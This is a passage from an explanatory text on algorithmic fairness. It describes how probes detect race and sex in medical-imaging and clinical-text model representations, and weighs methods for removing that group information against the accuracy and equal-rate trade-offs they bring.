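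None of these numbers has a label such as "race" or "fluid on the lungs". Group information can be spread thinly across many of them, and it can get there without anyone intending it. *FairSplit* trained a network only to recognise smiles in photographs, but the way the network's embeddings separated smiling from unsmiling faces correlated with sex.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the group from a representation.

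1. Take a model trained for its ordinary task, such as detecting disease, and freeze it so that nothing in it changes.
2. Run each person's image or text through the model and save the representation.
3. Train the probe to predict the group from some people's representations.
4. Test it on other people. All images of one person must stay on the same side of this split, or the probe could score well by recognising individuals.
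5. Report the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares the probe gets right in each group.

With two groups, this is 1 minus the balanced error rate. Many medical studies report AUC instead, and chance is 0.5 on both scales.

The simplest probe is a linear model of the numbers in the representation. So is the last layer of a disease model, but it has its own weights:

disease score = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ

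probe score = v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, point out that the two sets of weights may have nothing to do with each other. In an invented example, two numbers represent each patient:

| Patient | h₁ | h₂ | Disease score (h₁ + h₂) | Probe score (h₁ − h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
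| Ill, group A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ill, group B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy, group A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Healthy, group B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe identifies everyone's group, and each score uses both numbers. But equally ill patients in A and B get the same disease score, so, like the odd-number lender, the model holds group information and doesn't use it. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but may raise any number of false alarms.

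### Race in chest X-rays

Much of this research responds to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The X-rays came from three sources, including two public collections that later studies also use, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital than the training images.

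The researchers looked for a simple explanation and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses on record reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. They still predicted it well from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. The result of one check was less clear, since a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group had an AUC of only 0.75.

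Later work suggests that models detect race partly from how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, contribute a lot to race detection. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian, also attributes race detection largely to non-biological differences. Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients in the same way whatever their race. If the view differs between racial groups, that assumption is wrong, and a network can infer race partly from the view.

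Gichoya and colleagues trained whole networks to predict race, which tests what the image reveals. A probe instead tests what a model trained for another purpose has retained. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, fitted a linear probe to CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with their written reports. They also asked three experienced radiologists to guess the age, sex and race of the patients in 480 X-rays. The probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists guessed race only marginally better than chance. A doctor checking the model's work would therefore be unlikely to notice the race information available to the model.

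### What a high probe score can mean

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may learn to recognise the group from a representation that nobody trained to contain it. Glocker and colleagues showed this by fitting the same kind of probe to four networks. One had learned to detect disease from all patients' X-rays and another from White patients' only. A third had learned to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and had never processed a medical image. The fourth had random weights and no training at all. These are the AUCs on the CheXpert data:

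| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs scored just as well as the disease model, though it can't have learned anything about patients. The disease model's score alone therefore doesn't show that it learned to recognise race in order to diagnose patients. An untrained network transforms the image arbitrarily, but enough of the original survives for the probe to use. A probe score therefore needs a baseline from a network that had no opportunity to learn the group.

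Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict race, sex and disease together. Its AUC for race was on average about 0.17 higher than the probes'. The ordinary disease models had therefore kept much less usable information about race than a network can extract when trained to predict it.

The result also depends on the type of probe. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied a method that erases the group information a linear classifier can read from a chest X-ray representation. On RAD-DINO, a model built for X-rays, a linear probe's AUC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683. A nonlinear probe, which can also use interactions between the representation's values, still scored 0.994. An auditor using only the linear probe would have concluded that most of the information was gone.

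The auditor's classifier should be about as flexible as whatever model will use the data, as in tests on tables of inputs. A linear probe is a fair match for a linear disease classifier, but not for other developers' networks. A more flexible probe needs its own baseline because it can do more of the learning itself.

Like any measure of predictability, the score also depends on the population. For example, a probe that relies on whether patients stood or lay in bed for their X-ray would be useless at a clinic where everyone stands. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* similarly reports that networks using heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The networks seemed to predict race through other characteristics that differ between racial groups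 in large patient populations.

### Whether race recognition explains gaps in diagnosis

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that lead to different health outcomes, but their experiments didn't test that. They combined their finding with earlier reports that X-ray models miss disease more often in Black and female patients, and both could be true without being connected.

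Glocker and colleagues examined the gaps in "no finding", the label for an X-ray without disease. A false positive on this label means that the model classifies a sick patient as healthy. They used one threshold for all patients, chosen to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. For Black patients, the rate was three percentage points higher in the Stanford data and five points higher in the Boston data. The gaps stayed much the same when they tested each hospital's data with the model trained on the other's, which suggested that the gaps came from the mix of patients in the test data.

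The researchers then drew new test sets in which the racial groups matched in size, age and rate of disease. The false positive rates for "no finding" moved close to 20% in every group. A gap remained for fluid around the lungs, and on the Stanford data the models were worse at detecting it in Black patients. Resampling also can't correct wrong labels. If doctors missed disease more often in one group, some of its sick patients will be labeled healthy, and a model that repeats the mistake will look accurate.

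In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence that encoding demographic information is connected to unfairness. They trained thousands of disease models on the Boston data with different methods and settings, probed the models, and measured the gaps in missed disease between groups. Models with higher probe scores tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between probe score and gap was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting collapsed lung. Models that encoded less demographic information were also often fairer on data from new hospitals.

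The researchers took these correlations as a sign that models use demographic shortcuts. That is plausible, but a training setting could raise the probe score and widen the gap through separate mechanisms. Because the study compares whole models, it doesn't isolate the effect of the group information inside any of them.

The gaps may also have a simpler cause. Suppose a model gives every patient in group A a score 0.1 higher than an equally ill patient in group B. It separates ill from healthy patients equally well within each group, so the AUCs are the same. But a single threshold will flag more members of A, both ill and healthy. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. At each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. At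 one hospital, 107 models had a significant difference in false positive rates, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 did, with a median of 6.

The pattern also appeared when Lotfinia and colleagues built the classifiers on a network with random weights, so it doesn't require a network that has learned to recognise race. But the disease classifiers might still have used racial information, since Glocker and colleagues' probe could read race from random networks too. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check how the threshold works for each group before retraining a model.

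### Changing the representation to test for an effect

A more direct test is to alter the group information in the representation and see what happens to the diagnosis. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from the Boston data in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They tested combinations of 24 patient attributes (including age, sex, race and various illnesses), six frozen models and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart.

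1. Use linear regression to estimate how much of each number in the representation the attribute predicts.
2. Subtract that part.
3. Train a new linear classifier for the finding on what remains.
4. Measure how far its AUC falls below that of a classifier trained on the original representation.

In the two-number example, if each group has as many ill as healthy patients, the average representation is (1.5, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 0.5) for B. Subtracting each group's average leaves (0.5, 0.5) for every ill patient and (−0.5, −0.5) for every healthy one. The representations no longer differ between groups, and the disease is as easy to read as before, so the AUC doesn't fall.

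Real representations behaved much like this for sex and race:

| Attribute | AUC of a linear probe | Average fall in AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read than sex or race, but removing it had the largest effect of all 24 attributes. The size of the fall depended most on how closely an attribute was associated with the finding in the patients' records. That association explained about half of the variation in the falls, and the probe score added less than one percentage point. The coefficient-shift formula predicts the same pattern.

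Removing race also barely changed the racial gap in accuracy. The difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. When Kim and colleagues instead removed heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), the gap widened to 0.079. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that the best group's score minus the worst group's is always above zero in a finite sample, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty in the smaller groups accounts for part of the gap.

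The test is also limited because the subtraction removes only information that a linear model can detect. A nonlinear probe still recovered sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method. Removing sex or race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth of the effect of removing heart failure. The models were also frozen, so the results may not hold for a hospital that continues training a model on its own patients.

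AUC can fall even if the model didn't rely on the attribute itself. Subtracting the part of a representation that heart failure predicts also removes information about visible signs that tend to accompany heart failure, and the classifier may have been using those signs.

A small fall in performance after retraining shows that a classifier can do without the racial information, but the original classifier may still have used it. To check, an analyst can keep the original's weights fixed and shift one person's representation by the difference between the group averages. In the two-number example, that difference is (1, −1). Adding it to the representation of an ill member of B turns (1, 1) into (2, 0), the representation of an ill member of A. The disease score h₁ + h₂ stays at 2, so the model isn't using group membership. If the score were h₁ alone, it would rise from 1 to 2, and the model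 would be rating members of A as sicker than equally ill members of B. With real data, the shifted numbers may not match any possible patient, and the averages may differ for reasons other than group membership.

Kim and colleagues' results for race don't carry over to every attribute or measure. Askari and Golnari, who measured errors at a threshold and used a more flexible disease classifier, found that erasing linear information about age, race and sex together narrowed the age gaps in missed disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained whole networks for disease, which gives a model more opportunity to learn a shortcut than adding a classifier to a frozen network does.

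### Race in clinical notes and exported vectors

Group information in a representation can also matter even when it affects no decision. Organisations store representations, or vectors, so that other software can search, monitor or analyse records without processing the originals again. Staff who aren't allowed to read a patient's file may have access to its vector. *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* reports that vectors from two X-ray models leak patients' age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type.

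*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same happens with text. The study used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to summarise hospital discharge notes without giving it the race field from the patient's record. A language model splits text into short pieces and computes a vector for each, so a whole note can be represented in more than one way. The study tested the vector for the last piece before the summary begins, and the average of the vectors for all pieces.

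Their probes predicted which of five racial groups the hospital had recorded. They trained the probes on 20,000 examples and tested them on 2,500 from other patients, with equal numbers from each group, so chance accuracy was 0.20. Accuracy was about 0.23 for the last vector and about 0.32 for the average. Even the more accurate probe was wrong for about two in three patients, so it's a poor way to identify an individual's race. But its accuracy is well above chance, and someone with thousands of vectors could use it to select a set of patients in which one group is over-represented.

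Instructing the model to be neutral about demographics didn't remove the information. Accuracy on the last vector stayed at about 0.23, and 46% of the summaries now contained words such as "race" or "racial identity", mostly because the model echoed the instruction.

Liu and colleagues then retrained the model to make race hard to read from the last vector. At the best point in training, a linear probe on that vector had an accuracy of 0.203 and a nonlinear probe 0.206, both consistent with chance. But a linear probe on the average vector still reached about 0.32, and the researchers suggest this is because averaging collects small racial cues from the whole note. When they continued training with the same settings, the nonlinear probe's accuracy on the last vector rose again, to 0.228. An organisation therefore has to test the exact vector it stores, from the version of the model it uses.

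The nonlinear probe, though more flexible, didn't always outperform the linear one. On the retrained model's average vectors, it scored between 0.27 and 0.33, depending on the layers used, while the linear probe stayed close to 0.32. A single low score from a nonlinear probe can mean that its training went badly.

The summaries also revealed race. A separate language model guessed the recorded group correctly 29.9% of the time from the retrained model's summaries alone, and 29.8% of the time from summaries written by hospital staff. Much of the information is therefore in how doctors describe patients and their illnesses, and a model that summarises the notes faithfully will tend to pass it on.

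As with X-rays, these scores don't show whether the model treats patients differently based on their group. An analyst could test this by changing a cue to a patient's group in the notes, much as one could change the word "women's" on a CV, and comparing the model's summaries before and after.

Leakage of group information is also separate from the risk that someone could work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. In the Stanford data, Askari and Golnari found no link between how easily a patient's race or sex could be read and how exposed that patient was to this privacy risk. All 72 associations they tested were close enough to zero to count as negligible. The risk depended more on how the disease classifier was trained. With the same X-ray model underneath, an attacker could distinguish training patients from others with an AUC of 0.907 for a large nonlinear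 classifier and 0.694 for a linear one, although both detected disease about equally well.

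## What happens when group information is removed

If a process is unfair because its data predict a protected attribute, removing the group information should make it fair. Researchers have tried to remove it by deleting inputs, altering their values and retraining neural networks, but complete removal is difficult. When it succeeds, the model must give favourable decisions to every group at the same rate, which can make it less accurate and spread its mistakes less evenly across groups.

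### Deleting inputs

The simplest way to remove group information is to delete the inputs that best predict the group. In some of their experiments, Ceccon and colleagues delete the input most correlated with the protected attribute, retrain a classifier to predict the attribute from the remaining inputs, and repeat until the classifier does no better than chance.

Each deleted input may also have helped to predict the outcome. In the Californian census data, Sharma flagged education as a proxy for the racial category "some other race". Deleting just that one input slightly lowered a model's AUC for predicting an income above $50,000, from 0.896 to 0.887.

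Deleting information can also widen the gap between groups, as Gillis warned about credit pricing. In an invented example, a lender has 500 applicants from each group and knows whether each applicant has a long or short credit history.

| | Long history | Short history | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 people, 10% default | 100 people, 30% default | 14% default |
| Group B | 100 people, 10% default | 400 people, 15% default | 14% default |
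| Both | 10% default | 18% default | 14% default |

A short credit history is a weaker warning sign in group B, perhaps because many of its members borrow from lenders who don't report to credit bureaus. A model that uses group membership accounts for this and predicts an average default rate of 14% for each group. A model without it predicts 18% for everyone with a short history, and its predictions average 11.6% for group A and 16.4% for group B. Deleting the protected attribute therefore creates a gap of 4.8 points between groups that are equally likely to repay. The lender could close the gap by deleting credit history as well, but it would then predict 14% for everyone and be unable to tell a 10% risk from a 30% one.

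Deleting demographic inputs also does not correct skew in the examples a system learns from. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people uploaded by an advertiser and found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) cites earlier work by the same team showing that these audiences can reproduce the demographic skew of the original list. Facebook also offered Special Ad Audiences, a version without demographic inputs. But if 90% of the people on an employer's list are men, many of the interests that distinguish them from other users will be more common among men. A tool that searches for those interests can still produce a mostly male audience.

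### Aligning each input across groups

Feldman and colleagues alter the inputs instead of deleting them. Their repair procedure works on one numerical input at a time.

1. Rank the people in each group by their value on the input.
2. At each rank, find the median of the groups' values. With two groups, this is the point halfway between them.
3. Give everyone at that rank the median value.

In their invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625. The repaired scores have the same distribution for both sexes, so they can't be used to predict sex. Everyone keeps their rank within their own sex, so an employer can still pick the strongest candidates.

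An analyst can also move each value only part of the way. A half repair would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5. This keeps more accuracy than a full repair but leaves some group information in the data.

A full repair reduced accuracy by very different amounts on different datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the share of cases a model gets right for each outcome, so guessing scores 50%. On the Adult income data, repairing for sex lowered the score from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, repairing for age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. The Adult drop leaves out part of the loss, because the model that scored 74% already excluded inputs without a natural order, such as occupation. Repairing the Adult data for race and sex together reduced accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs.

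The repair raises a legal problem because whoever carries it out must know each applicant's group. A score of 500 becomes 625 for a man, but a woman with the same score would get a much lower one. Changing people's scores according to their sex looks a lot like disparate treatment. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the *Ricci* case, in which the Supreme Court found that a city had committed disparate treatment by discarding the results of a promotion exam because of their disparate impact. They note that an institution could rank people within another category instead. For example, a Texas law guarantees university admission to the top tenth of every high school class, and a student's school correlates with race.

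The repair also does not remove group information that appears only when inputs are combined. In the earlier variation on the two-district example, the district and the house number reveal the group only in combination, so each input alone already has the same distribution in both groups. The repair therefore changes nothing, and anyone can still work out every applicant's group from the two inputs.

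### Adjusting a flagged input

Sharma's feature adjuster doesn't need an applicant's group at the time of the decision. It changes a flagged input by an amount that depends on the person's other inputs:

adjusted value = original value + g(other inputs)

A training procedure chooses the function g using data that do record the group. The procedure is designed to lower the highest group share in any region of the input, the quantity Sharma's proxy test measures, while keeping the corrections small. The lender then gives its model the adjusted value instead of the original.

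These are the results for education in the Californian data, where the group makes up about 12% of the population. The last column compares each version with deleting education altogether.

| Version of education | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 0.0102 |
| With random noise added | 26% | 0.0011 |
| Moderate adjustment | 16% | 0.0079 |
| Strong adjustment | 14% | 0.0052 |
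| Deleted | 11% | 0 |

The moderate adjustment removed most of the excess concentration and kept 77% of education's contribution to the predictions. Random noise destroyed most of that contribution but barely lowered the group share. On artificial data, every input that had failed the proxy test passed it after adjustment. The inputs most useful for prediction kept 68% to 90% of their contribution.

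But the adjustment hides group information only when the input is considered alone. The model also receives all the other inputs, and g depends only on them, so a flexible enough model can learn g, subtract it and recover the original value. The complete file holds as much information as before, so an ideal classifier would predict the group from it just as well. Sharma presents the method as a treatment for single inputs and leaves combinations of inputs to tests for disparate impact.

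### Training a network to hide the group

For images and text, developers instead change the network that processes the data. In adversarial training, they train a second network, the adversary, to predict the group from the first network's internal representation. They train the first network both to predict the outcome and to make the adversary fail.

Beating the adversary is weak evidence that the group information is gone. The first network has to defeat only that one adversary, and a fresh probe, trained after the representation is frozen, may find patterns that the adversary missed. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested this on the Stanford chest X-rays with sex as the protected attribute, using eight strengths of adversary and five training runs. Fresh probes still recovered sex with an average AUC of about 0.95, compared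 with 0.96 to 0.98 for ordinary networks. Some of the adversarially trained networks still made decisions with only small gaps between the sexes, so a small gap doesn't show that a network has lost the group information.

The researchers also compared several other methods on one task, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs). They did only one training run per setting, so small differences mean little.

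| Method | AUC for edema | Probe's AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Erasing what a linear classifier can read | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| Several adversaries at once | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 |
| Penalty on HSIC, the kernel measure | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 |
| Obliviator, a nonlinear erasure method | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Same output for every patient | 0.500 | 0.502 |

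In general, the methods in the table that hid sex more thoroughly also made the diagnosis worse. The last row is the extreme case, a network that carries no information at all, and therefore none about sex. Linear erasure had almost no effect on either number. In some other settings, linear probes fell close to chance while nonlinear probes still recovered sex well. Askari and Golnari found a similar pattern with a different X-ray model.

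Earlier studies have reported that adversarial training and similar methods make models fairer. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the benefit probably came from removing only some of the group information. If so, those studies support reducing group information, but not eliminating it.

### Why full removal forces equal decision rates

Group information is fully removed from a representation when the representation has the same distribution in every group. Any model whose decisions depend only on such a representation must satisfy demographic parity, which requires every group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate.

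1. The model approves a person if their representation falls in some set S, and rejects them otherwise.
2. The share of group A that the model approves is therefore the share of A whose representations fall in S. The same is true of group B.
3. After full removal, the representations of A and B have the same distribution, so equal shares of the two groups fall in S.
4. The model therefore approves equal shares of A and B.

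In symbols, with Z for the representation:

P(approved | A) = P(Z in S | A) = P(Z in S | B) = P(approved | B)

The argument holds for every choice of S, so a developer can't avoid the result by training a different model on the same representation or by moving the threshold for everyone. But equal approval rates don't require removing group information. The odd-number lender approves 50% of each group from a file that predicts group well.

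### What equal rates cost

Flagging groups at equal rates limits a model's accuracy when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and a model flags the same share q of each group.

If the model flags 20% of each group, it must miss at least 10 of every 100 people in A, because 30 are ill and it flags only 20. In B, it must wrongly flag at least 10 of every 100, because only 10 are ill. The two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points. If it flags 30% of each group, it can be right about everyone in A but must be wrong about at least 20% of B. If it flags 10%, it must instead be wrong about at least 20% of A.

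In general, a model that flags a share q of a group in which a share π is ill must be wrong about at least |π − q| of that group. Adding the two groups gives

error in A + error in B ≥ |π_A − q| + |q − π_B| ≥ |π_A − π_B|

So no choice of q can bring the sum below 20 points in this example, however much information the model has about each patient. The bound applies only to the sum, so the whole amount can fall on one group, possibly the one that removing group information was meant to help.

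The bound doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose. If a model's error rates already add up to 40 points, it satisfies the bound before group information is removed. The bound restricts accurate models the most.

Equal decision rates also conflict with equalized odds, the condition that true positive and false positive rates are the same in every group. Suppose the model flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. It then flags 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of A, but 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% of B. The 12-point gap equals the difference in disease rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.2 × 0.6). To close the gap while keeping equalized odds, the model would have to flag ill and healthy people at the same rate, so its flags would not help identify who is ill.

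### Full removal on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues measured these drawbacks on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks, using fair normalizing flows, which transform the data so that the groups' distributions match. This method removed more of the group information than adversarial training did. The best probes' AUC for predicting the group fell to between 0.52 and 0.58 on the tabular data and to about 0.63 on the X-rays.

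For the results below, the researchers widened the gap between the groups' outcome rates by deleting half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. In the Adult data, this cut the share of women earning more than $50,000 from 11% to 6%, while the share for men stayed at 31%. Each entry gives the figure for an ordinary model, then the figure after full removal.

| Task | Groups | Difference in outcome rates | Gap in decision rates | Equalized-odds gap | AUC for the task |
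|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | Sex | 25 points | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| High-level job (Dutch census) | Sex | 42 points | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
| Violent crime in US communities | Racial make-up | 54 points | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| Credit default (Taiwan) | Sex | 13 points | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 30 points | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
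| Edema | Sex | 10 points | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| Enlarged heart | Sex | 8 points | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

The groups' decision rates became nearly equal on every task, as the proof requires. Accuracy fell most where the groups' outcome rates differed most, and the X-ray models lost almost none. Across all 2,040 evaluations, including those in other settings, no model's combined error fell below the theoretical bound after the researchers allowed for the small remaining gaps in decision rates.

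The effect on equalized odds was less consistent. The gap grew on four tasks and shrank on three, even though Parikh and colleagues describe full removal as damaging equalized odds in general. The theorem implies only that some gap must remain when outcome rates differ. An ordinary model can start with a larger gap, so removal can shrink it.

The result also depends on the threshold. For the table above, the researchers chose each model's threshold to maximize the difference between its true and false positive rates. With a standard threshold of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap on the Adult data fell from 0.39 to 0.06 after removal, and of the five tabular tasks, only the Dutch one still had a larger gap after removal than before. Parikh and colleagues explain that the altered models rarely give anyone a probability above 0.5 when the outcome is uncommon. A model that flags almost nobody has small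 gaps because it flags few people in any group. The Dutch result is the most robust, since the gap grew at both thresholds. The gap was also 0.27 after removal in the original Dutch data, with no cases deleted.

Full removal made the predicted probabilities too high for women and too low for men. On the Adult data, the model overestimated women's chances of a high income by an average of about 12 percentage points and underestimated men's by about 11. On the edema task, it overestimated women's risk by 7 points and underestimated men's by 3. A doctor who relied on the edema predictions would investigate too many women and too few men.

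### Removing information only among people with the same outcome

A narrower kind of removal aligns the groups within each outcome. Ill members of A and B must have the same distribution of representations, and so must healthy members. The groups may still differ overall, because one contains more ill people. The four-step proof then applies to ill and healthy people separately, so the model satisfies equalized odds, meaning it flags the same share of ill people in both groups and the same share of healthy people in both groups.

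This outcome-conditional removal did better on nearly every measure in Parikh and colleagues' main results. On the Adult data, it lowered the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.08, while task AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.86. Task AUC fell by no more than 0.03 on any of the seven tasks. The equalized-odds gap shrank on all of them except the crime data, where one group had fewer than 80 test cases with one of the two outcomes.

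Some of these figures are doubtful, though. A more detailed table in the paper lists the results for the same condition run by run, and the equalized-odds gap on the Adult data is 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.08 in the main results. On the Dutch data, the detailed figures are 0.06 or 0.07, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 0.05. The two tables may describe different settings of the method, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The X-ray results don't have this problem, and the gap there fell from 0.10 to 0.02 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.01 for an enlarged heart.

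The X-ray experiments also tested partial removal. For edema, the ordinary kind of removal reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02 at half strength, but only to 0.05 at nearly full strength. For an enlarged heart, the gap was 0.01 at half strength and 0.05 at nearly full strength. Removing some of the group information helped, but removing more undid part of the benefit. This fits the researchers' view that ordinary models encode more about the group than they need.

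Outcome-conditional removal has another advantage when a model moves to a new population. If a disease becomes more common among women but looks the same in each patient, ill women and ill men remain aligned. Full removal lacks this protection because it depends on the proportions of ill and healthy people in each group. In one test, the researchers trained models on groups with equal outcome rates, then used them on groups with very different rates. After full removal, the gap in decision rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19. After outcome-conditional removal, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the gap in decision rates grew to 0.32.

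If ill women tend to have a more severe form of the disease than ill men, aligning the two groups gives the same representation to patients with different severities. A doctor could then no longer read severity from the score in the same way for both sexes. A developer also needs reliable outcome data to know which people to align.

### Equal rates from a blind model

Some methods aim directly for equal decision rates across groups. The developer uses the protected attribute during training to penalise unequal rates, but the finished model doesn't receive it. These methods are appealing because the model seems to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that such a model can still treat groups differently by using a proxy for the protected attribute.

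Researchers created synthetic hiring records with two inputs, work experience and hair length. In these records, employers had hired men at a much higher rate than women. Women had longer hair, but hair length had played no part in past hiring. The researchers then used a published method to train a model that did not take gender as an input to equalise the hiring rates. It nearly succeeded, by favouring people with long hair over people with short hair who had considerably more experience.

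Hair length was useless for predicting who would be hired on merit, but the model used it because it indicated sex. The model therefore hired some long-haired men it would otherwise have rejected, and turned away some of the best-qualified women because their hair was short. An ordinary model trained on the same records would have given hair length little weight if experience already explained past hiring, so in this case the proxy use came from trying to equalise the groups without using sex as an input.

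The researchers acknowledge that few employers would record hair length, but the same thing can happen with an ordinary input such as location. In the two-lender example, a blind lender that wants to approve more of group B has to favour the South. This also helps the 100 members of A who live there, but not the 100 members of B in the North.

As a more direct alternative, Lipton and colleagues propose ranking the candidates in each group by merit and setting a separate threshold for each group. The employer then hires the best-rated women and the best-rated men. This equalises the rates without changing the order within either group, but the employer has to use sex openly, which the blind model was supposed to avoid. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that blind methods of this kind ignore what caused the disparity and, once in use, could change people's incentives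 in ways that amplify the injustices the methods are meant to address.

### When the records are biased

The drawbacks described so far depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. Removing group information is easier to defend when those outcomes are wrong. Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may be the desired result if a model was accurate only because it reproduced discriminatory decisions.

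In the example with disease rates of 30% and 10%, suppose 30% of group B are in fact ill, like group A, but doctors have missed two thirds of the cases in that group. A model that identifies every ill person correctly will flag 30% of each group. Judged against the records, it appears wrong about 20% of group B. The bound of 20 points still holds, but it now reflects the doctors' errors rather than the model's.

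A model can learn a bias against a group only if its inputs help identify the group's members. Suppose 80% of each group in the two-lender example repay their loans, but the lender's files wrongly list a quarter of B's repayers as defaulters. The files show repayment rates of 80% for A and 60% for B. A model trained on the district will predict 76% for the North and 64% for the South. If the lender removes the district from the inputs, the model predicts 70% for everyone, and the false difference between the districts disappears.

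Ceccon and colleagues tested this by corrupting the training data. They changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative ones, trained ordinary models on the result, and tested the models on uncorrupted data. They measured the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The table shows the two datasets where the gap grew most and the two with the weakest proxies.

| Data | AUC for predicting the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
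|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult income, sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Census employment, race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Biased labels did far more damage in datasets whose inputs revealed the group. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the proxies were responsible. Deleting inputs within a single dataset gives stronger evidence. On the Adult data, the more inputs related to sex the researchers deleted, the less the gap grew as they corrupted the labels.

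This is the best experimental support for treating predictability as a warning sign, because a high score means that a model can pick up any bias in its labels. The researchers could check which models were right because they had the original labels, which developers lack. Someone with only the corrupted records would see measured accuracy fall when group information was removed, but couldn't tell whether the removal had eliminated a bias or a real difference between groups.

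Removing group information doesn't correct the records either. In the lending example, the model without the district predicts 70% when the true rate is 80%, so it now underestimates A as well as B. Ceccon and colleagues saw something similar in the census employment data, where the inputs are weak predictors of race. As they changed more of the disadvantaged group's labels, the true positive rate fell for the advantaged group too. A lender that knew how its records were wrong could do better by keeping the group information. If it knew that a quarter of B's repayers were listed as defaulters, it could divide B's recorded repayment rate of 60% by 0.75 to recover the true 80%, but it would need to know who belongs to B.

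## Which correlated features law and moral theory count as proxies

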